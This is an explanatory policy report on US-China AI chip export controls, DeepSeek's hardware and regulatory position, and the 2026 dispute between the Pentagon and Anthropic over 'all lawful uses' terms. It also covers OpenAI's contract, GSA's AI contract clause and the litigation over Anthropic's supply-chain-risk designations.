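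There are also substantial arguments that the charge is an unconstitutional tax on exports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, consumer products and the public sector, so it is unclear whether anyone except an exporter to China will pay. The chips seem to enter the country only so that the government can test and tax them, which the Congressional Research Service suggests might amount to "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because they burdened exporting, even though they did not tax the goods themselves. The government can charge exporters for services it provides, but this charge is based on the value of the goods, so it does not look like payment for a test.

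The objections look stronger than the defence, at least for chips imported into America only to be re-exported, but a court may never decide the matter. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked to see company records, not to cancel the arrangement. Chinese developers have even less reason than Nvidia to challenge the terms, because they want the chips and pay the tariff only indirectly.

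### How few chips arrived

A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, two months after Trump's announcement (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The next day Nvidia said it had a licence for a small number but did not know whether China would let them in. In March Huang announced that both governments had cleared the sales and that Nvidia was restarting production (RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia still had not delivered any.

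Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had begun, but there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Shepardson and Freifeld, who covered the hearing for Reuters, also reported that Commerce had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A listing would require American suppliers to get a licence before shipping anything to DeepSeek, and BIS would probably refuse. Washington can therefore still threaten the company with a listing, separately from its rules on particular chips.

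Sales picked up over the summer. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval.

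The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The same report implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion in sales amounts to roughly 64,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies having 10,000 each. A stockpile of 600,000 would have cost over $22 billion. Nvidia may not have booked most of those chips as sales, the chips may have been much cheaper, or the figure may be too high. But even a stockpile of 120,000 would have been more than the internet companies are known to have received in total.

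On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. The announcement came five days after Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, resigned, and one day after BIS released its rule on rented computing power.

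### Why Beijing held the chips back

Beijing had started to discourage purchases well before the H200. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington reopened H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders. It also summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems with the chip. China also tightened customs checks and subsidised data centres that used Chinese chips, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, a Czech report that relays the Financial Times.

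When Trump offered the H200, Chinese officials discussed ways to let in some chips without losing customers for Huawei. One proposal would have required buyers to explain why no domestic chip would do, and another would have required them to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. Officials told companies in January 2026 that they could prepare orders, but by May buyers had pulled back after new guidance. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. The companies were to use the chips for training, while Beijing wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference (running a finished model for its users).

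That division makes sense from Beijing's point of view. Chinese chips are closest to adequate for inference, so sending that work to Huawei gives it customers and experience without setting developers back much. The H200 is hardest to replace for training.

Beijing also has a good argument for accepting some drawbacks. In April 2025 Washington cut off the H20 with an unpublished letter, and a developer that had planned its next data centre around that chip had no warning and no appeal. Every H200 that a company installs, along with Nvidia's software, makes another cutoff more damaging. The 25% tariff may have added to Beijing's concerns. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* notes that the chips pass through American territory so that the US government can collect its share, which reportedly made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

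Both governments seem to believe that selling H200s to China would slow its move to its own chips. This is the American case for the sales, and it is partly why Chinese officials hesitated to allow them. Their hesitation makes the American argument more plausible, but it also explains why the policy achieved so little, since it depended on Beijing letting the chips in.

Developers bear most of the cost. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The size of the order suggests that these companies are not satisfied with domestic chips.

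### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Reports that DeepSeek "runs on" Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors, can refer to pre-training, post-training or inference. In pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of text. This requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks or months, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. Post-training adjusts the pre-trained model and usually takes far less computing. Inference, in which the model responds to users' requests, is easier still to spread across many machines because the requests don't depend on each other.

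The evidence is strongest for inference. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend "supernodes", large clusters of linked chips, supported them. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, could cost up to 12 times as much to use as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". According to the article, DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new supernodes arrived. A company has little reason to advertise a shortage of its own product, so this is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek was counting on Ascend and did not yet have enough.

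Claims about training on Chinese chips come mostly from parties with an interest in them. Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash but not how much, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. In June a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026) pointed out in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the announcement came from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. Even if the claim is accurate, it covers only post-training, because DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model. Feng (2026) reported at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

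An American official gave a very different account of DeepSeek's hardware, telling Reuters before V4 came out that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, a Russian account of the interview, notes that the official explained neither how DeepSeek got the chips nor how Washington knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American hardware, which would make the accusation difficult to check. The claim remains unproven, but because of it nobody outside DeepSeek can assume that V4 was trained on Chinese chips.

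Software is a large part of the difficulty. Most AI programs are written for Nvidia's hardware and programming tools. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a July 2026 field study, examined vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and the separate version of it that runs on Ascend. Even for inference, which is supposedly easier than training, the Ascend version rewrites or replaces substantial parts of the original, and how well it matches the Nvidia version depends on the release.

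DeepSeek has been helping Huawei close this gap. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that each company supplies what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek has the models but "cannot buy the compute it needs". They consider Huawei's software already mature, a much more favourable assessment than the field study's, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

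In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Until then, DeepSeek had used Ascend mainly for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). This is still only a plan, and a competitive V5 would be much better evidence of Ascend's training capability than anything Huawei has announced.

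### Permission to launch in China

In addition to Beijing's controls on chips, a developer has to satisfy the CAC before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general-purpose chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

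The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer checks its training data and tests the model. Under a technical standard from 2024, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breach of privacy. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer.
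2. The developer sends its assessment and supporting documents to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there can put their own questions to the model and ask for changes.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the service goes on a public list and receives a filing number, which the provider has to display.

The developer separately files details of its algorithm through an online system. A company that builds a product on another developer's filed model usually completes a shorter registration with its local office.

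Chinese law calls this process filing, but it works much like licensing because a provider that launches without a filing number risks being ordered to shut down. The limit on refusals prevents a model from passing by declining to discuss anything political. The process lets the regulator correct a model before millions of people use it. However, the developer has to satisfy officials whose judgement of a sensitive answer may change with politics, and it cannot apply to another Chinese regulator instead.

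### Manus tries to leave

If both governments make things difficult, a company might move, as the start-up Butterfly Effect tried to do. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and made Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports). In the summer of 2025 the company became a Singapore business and laid off staff in China. On 29 December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

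Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation into Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but in the spring Beijing ordered the companies to reverse it on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. Some users would lose whatever they had created since the day of the sale unless they saved it by 23 August. The company explained that it had "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

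Beijing presumably held that engineers in China had built the technology, and that moving the company abroad shouldn't let an American competitor buy it. If Manus had succeeded, other start-ups could have done the same. Manus argued that it was by then a Singapore business with few ties to China. Both Manus and Meta still gave way, which suggests that China had leverage over at least one of them. The founders' remaining ties to the country seem the most likely source of that leverage.

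Beijing stopped Manus's sale to Meta, but the company kept operating from Singapore and had raised $500 million by October, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Relocating seems to have let Manus run its business and find investors, but not sell itself to Meta.

DeepSeek would find it much harder to leave. It raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion, in its second funding round in autumn 2026. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that state capital provided over a fifth of the money, and that most outside investors have no votes, with an exception for national funds. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps control, but the state is now an owner as well as a regulator. The money does little to relieve DeepSeek's chip shortage, because the company can afford far more Nvidia hardware than the US and Chinese governments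 will let it buy.

### Releasing the weights

A developer that can't leave China can still release its model abroad. DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Once thousands of people have copies, neither a government nor the developer can recall them. The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic cut off foreign users because they reached the models through Anthropic's own service. A similar order wouldn't affect copies already downloaded abroad.

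The National Law Review reports that Chinese models account for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. This figure probably exaggerates the Chinese share of the whole market, since many large companies buy directly from American developers. The Review also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of around 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The UAE's K2 Think, part of the country's effort to have its own AI, is built on Qwen.

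Open weights also ease the chip shortage. A European company that downloads V4 runs it on its own Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek reaches users it doesn't have the hardware to serve. But it may earn nothing from them, and it can't make them adopt the next version.

Publishing a model protects that model much better than it protects the company that made it, because both governments still have power over the next version. DeepSeek needs a great many chips to train that version, and publishing a model does not supply any. It also still has to file if it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, whatever it has released abroad. Beijing could also order developers not to publish the weights of future models. Foreign users face some legal risk too. The National Law Review warns that a business with exposure to American export controls can violate them through the way it works with a Chinese model.

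### How far behind are they?

The most careful estimates of the gap come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. In July it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The same month Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked first on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but one leaderboard is weaker evidence than a broad evaluation. In November Lee Kai-fu, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, roughly guessed that DeepSeek's models trail American models by about 10% in capability and cost 5% to 10% as much.

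The gap of six to eight months after four years of controls reflects both Chinese engineers' skill at saving computing power and the ways around the controls. V3 shows what those engineers could do with a deliberately weakened chip. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, and some have bought them through intermediaries. American officials allege that DeepSeek also used distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. If that is true, DeepSeek used its competitors' own products to gain some of the capability that the chip limits had held back. CAISI's estimates therefore measure how Chinese developers have done under leaky controls. They could mean that the controls don't matter very much, but they are little guide to how developers would do under tight ones.

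The limits show more clearly in how many people a developer can serve. DeepSeek wanted to sell a model in April but had to price it to reduce demand. The tripled price of H200 servers and the millions of weaker cards on order also suggest a shortage. A developer can be short of chips and still score well, because a benchmark needs only enough chips to run the test.

Conditions for Chinese developers are likely to get harder before they get easier. Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, and the November rule restricts renting compute abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures to that rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). For some months, developers will keep releasing models they began training before these changes, so any effect on capability should become visible only during 2027.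 DeepSeek is due to find out at about the same time whether Huawei's chips can train V5.

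## The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to demand new terms from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, overriding Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. Neither side gave way, and at the end of February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

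### From the contract to the break

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. It also chose OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for the same programme. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's one-year contract had the same ceiling. The ceiling did not commit the Pentagon to spending the full amount, so Anthropic might have earned much less.

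Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the models' uses.

The two sides were already arguing about terms in late 2025. The Department of War (2026) made its position a general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memo on AI strategy signed by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a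 greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to accept the demand. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from government systems and contracts on security grounds. They said they might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to take the technology on the Pentagon's terms.

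On Wednesday night the Pentagon sent its "best and final offer", according to a CBS News report cited by Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording looked like a compromise but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon did not immediately respond to Fortune, so this is only Anthropic's description of the draft. Amodei publicly refused the offer on Thursday, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". On Friday Trump issued his order to the agencies, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Lawfare reports that Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and that Anthropic promised to challenge any designation in court.

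### The two exceptions

The first exception was mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets, but it argued that the law on watching Americans had not kept up with AI. As an example, Amodei said the government can buy detailed commercial records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to read them all. A capable model could combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do so for millions of people.

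The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic did not object to the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and Amodei accepted that full autonomy "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current models are too unreliable for it and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

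Only the surveillance exception therefore looks like a refusal on principle. Anthropic said such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and a better model would make it more intrusive. The weapons exception depends on the state of the technology, so the two sides could have agreed on a test that a model had to pass before Anthropic lifted the exception. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses left no room for such an agreement.

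### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon could argue that voters elect the president and Congress, but not Anthropic. On this view, a supplier's usage policy should not be able to stop an operation that the law allows and the chain of command has approved. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

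The department also needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. A commander who plans around a model cannot have it refuse halfway through, and cannot wait while a company decides whether a task counts as "surveillance". Fortune suggests the dispute could rest on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous". Exceptions based on unclear terms would give the company some control over operations, even if it never meant to use that control.

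The Pentagon also said the law already ruled out what Anthropic feared. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", DW reported. He also denied that it wanted autonomous weapons that work without human involvement.

Parnell's answer is weakest on commercial data. If the government may lawfully buy and analyse the records, calling mass surveillance illegal does not help the people in them, unless the department counts such analysis as surveillance. Anthropic also asked, in effect, why the department needed permission for uses it had no interest in. The Pentagon could reply that it was resisting the precedent, because if one supplier could write exceptions, others would want their own.

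The Pentagon's case is better on weapons, because the military has its own rules for testing them and can find out whether a model is reliable enough. But Anthropic knew its model's faults better than any customer, and a manufacturer may reasonably decline to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. Amodei added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither exception had so far slowed the military's use of Claude. That is useful evidence, though Anthropic would know only about problems the military had reported to it.

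The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI, though this would not have helped either side by Friday. He took the point about elected authority more seriously than the Pentagon did, because the department is only one part of an elected government and Congress is the part that can update the law.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

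Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence and fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Under the implementing regulations, the government puts a priority rating on an order and can specify a delivery date. This is easy to apply to a factory. If the army and an airline both want the same engine, the manufacturer builds the army's first.

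It is much less clear what the Act would require from Anthropic. Rozenshtein distinguishes two possible demands: that Anthropic supply the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, and that it retrain Claude to do things it would otherwise refuse. The difference matters because a model's limits come from several places. A contract or usage policy forbids certain uses, and separate filters, called classifiers, can detect and block some of them. Training also makes the model itself inclined to refuse some requests, so it may keep refusing them after the contractual restrictions are removed.

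The government has a reasonable argument on the contractual restrictions, because Anthropic already sold the service to the military and the Act exists to make suppliers accept orders they would rather not take. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is one of its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and that the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet those terms. The government might reply that this phrase concerns things like price and credit, and that Anthropic hardly sells to national security customers on standard terms, since it builds custom models for them.

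The government would find it harder to make Anthropic retrain Claude than to make it remove terms. The same regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without its trained refusals is arguably a different product. Anthropic could also object on free-speech grounds to an order about what its model must write when asked. The government would need the company's engineers to do the work, and would have trouble telling whether they had done it well. Rozenshtein thinks the ambiguities in the statute "cut both ways", so both demands had some chance of succeeding.

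Senators Warren and Kim, in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, objected to either use, saying Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies and protect national security. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Associated Press, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026), so a long legal fight might have outlasted it.

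### Are the two threats consistent?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the same objection.

The Pentagon could have answered that a supplier can be dangerous because it is essential. If the military relies on Claude and Anthropic can restrict what it does, the military might want to use the two powers in sequence, compelling supply for now and removing the company once it has a replacement.

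That works as a strategy but is legally awkward. The usual worry about a supply-chain risk is that an adversary might use a product to spy or commit sabotage. Someone who believed that about Claude would not demand that Anthropic supply more of it with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had also promised a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon dropped it, and offered to keep Claude available in the meantime on the terms Anthropic had proposed. That offer makes it harder to argue that the company might cut off the military in the middle of an operation.

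The two threats could put pressure on Anthropic even if they were inconsistent, because the company only had to believe that the government might carry out one of them. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act in favour of the designation. Compelling Anthropic would have tied the Pentagon to an unwilling supplier. The Pentagon could exclude the company without its cooperation, and by then it had another supplier.

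### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's refusal, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claims the same two "red lines" as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also quotes the main clauses, which let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then set out limits. After several days of criticism, OpenAI published additions on 2 March.

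| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's agreement of 27 February | OpenAI's additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No published change |
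| High-stakes decisions | No exception | No decisions that the same authorities reserve for human approval | No published change |

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules, because it forbids the system from independently directing a weapon only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and the department can rewrite that policy. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But in the published wording, only a directive on testing has a specific date, so the Pentagon could argue that the phrase about human control refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

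The first version of the surveillance clause had similar problems. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring leaves room for monitoring with some constraints, and the government could say that records anyone can buy are not "private information". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new kinds of legal surveillance, TechRadar reported.

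The additions address Anthropic's main example by ruling out the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If current law lets the government buy and analyse such records, the additions are stricter than the law. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

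The first added sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already unlawful. The next sentence makes this reading harder to defend, because it includes the department's understanding that the ban covers purchased data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. An agency that watches foreigners also collects messages from the Americans they talk to, and could say that it never set out to monitor those Americans. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations had raised further questions about how far it would go along with the government. On 3 March the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

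OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls than on the contract. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement doesn't provide. Cloud deployment makes some uses harder, but a weapon with a good data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. Classifiers may also struggle to detect forbidden surveillance, because summarising one person's records looks much the same whether the person is a foreign agent or an American protester.

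The published clauses do not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon could say that OpenAI has broken its promise to allow all lawful uses, and OpenAI could point to its control over its own safety systems. If the government violates the contract, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end it, but OpenAI would have to be willing to do that knowing how the administration had treated Anthropic.

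OpenAI's weapons clause mostly restates existing rules, but its amended surveillance clause probably limits the Pentagon. OpenAI's claim that its guarantees are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract depends mainly on technical controls that outsiders can't inspect.

Google's and xAI's terms are harder to judge because they cannot be compared clause by clause. OpenAI alleged that other, unnamed labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but it was defending its own deal. The Associated Press reported in the week of the ultimatum that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network. This shows that the others were willing to sell, but it does not show what limits they kept. The January memo required "any lawful use" wording in all contracts for AI services, so any developer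 that wanted new Pentagon work had to expect it.

### How rivals changed the bargain

At the start of the year, a refusal by Anthropic would have hurt the Pentagon more than the company. The Center for American Progress described Claude as the only frontier model in classified settings, and the six-month transition suggests the military could not replace it immediately. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Amodei said it had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the contract's maximum value.

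Because OpenAI was willing to sign, the Pentagon could now lose Claude without giving up frontier models on classified networks, even if the change took some months. The memo had already told officials to buy systems whose parts they could replace quickly without the main contractor's help, which would make this kind of switch easier. As more developers sign, the Pentagon loses less when any one of them refuses.

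Anthropic could bear losing one customer, but the designation might also lead other companies to avoid a supplier that the government had called a security risk. The Center for American Progress warned that the label could destroy Anthropic's business ahead of its expected stock market listing. The threat to this wider business was the Pentagon's main leverage, since the contract alone was worth too little to change the company's mind.

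Refusing also brought Anthropic benefits that the Pentagon may not have expected. The Decoder reported that some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which became the top app in Apple's App Store. This gave Anthropic some public support in the dispute, though a week at the top of the charts would not make up for losing large business customers.

OpenAI gained leverage too. Its employees publicly questioned the deal, and Axios called it "on thin ice" if it did not address the worry about surveillance. The Pentagon had just broken with one leading developer, and losing another within days would have been embarrassing. This probably helps explain why it agreed so quickly to wording on bought data that was close to what Anthropic had been asking for. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and that it doesn't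 know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. One likely reason is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" first and negotiated the limits afterwards, while Anthropic wanted its exceptions in place before it signed.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the civilian government, released a draft contract clause with similar terms on 6 March, a week after the break. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the clause in the context of the Anthropic dispute, although GSA's text does not mention the company.

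The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft specified that this did not require a company to retrain a model or alter its weights, which the Pentagon might have sought under the Defense Production Act. A developer would have had to drop its usage policy and probably switch off some filters, but could have kept the model's trained refusals.

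The draft applied well beyond companies that sell directly to the government. It overrode any conflicting commercial terms and made the main contractor responsible for the model supplier's compliance. An office-software company that built a product on Claude, for example, would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance.

Industry objected strongly to the licence and to the draft's ban on foreign AI components, which according to Jenner & Block (2026) would have included open-source data and research. GSA extended the comment period and published a much milder version on 17 June. That version limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of each contract and to features the supplier sells commercially (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Jenner & Block note that it also dropped the ban on refusals.

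Anthropic had faced the Pentagon alone, with a rival ready to take its place. In the GSA process, many companies objected to the same draft before any had to sign it, so GSA could not easily turn to a more willing supplier. GSA also had less reason to insist, because a civilian agency that buys a model to summarise documents loses little if the licence covers only that work.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms. It applies to new GSA solicitations in which a large language model is a material feature of the purchase, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes several changes from the June version but mentions no return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals.

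The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If the licence still covers only the work in each contract, a developer's ban on mass surveillance should still apply under a contract to summarise documents, but might not under one that called for surveillance. The government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

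For now the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from GSA's ordinary purchasing regulations and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA has not given dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

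## The supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic in court

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic filed two court cases, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes. It won in California, where a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. It lost in Washington, so in late November the Pentagon could still bar it from defence work.

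Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, a little over an hour after Trump's order to the agencies, and said that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notice was dated 3 March and reached the company the next day, according to its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how it works. The defence secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence, direct forces or form part of a weapon. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that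 the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The statute does not let him exclude a company from other agencies or make defence contractors stop using it for unrelated work.

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which allows a shortened procedure for urgent national security needs. Hegseth used that procedure, but only for the Pentagon's own contracts. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company on defence work. Those contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

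| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | A person |
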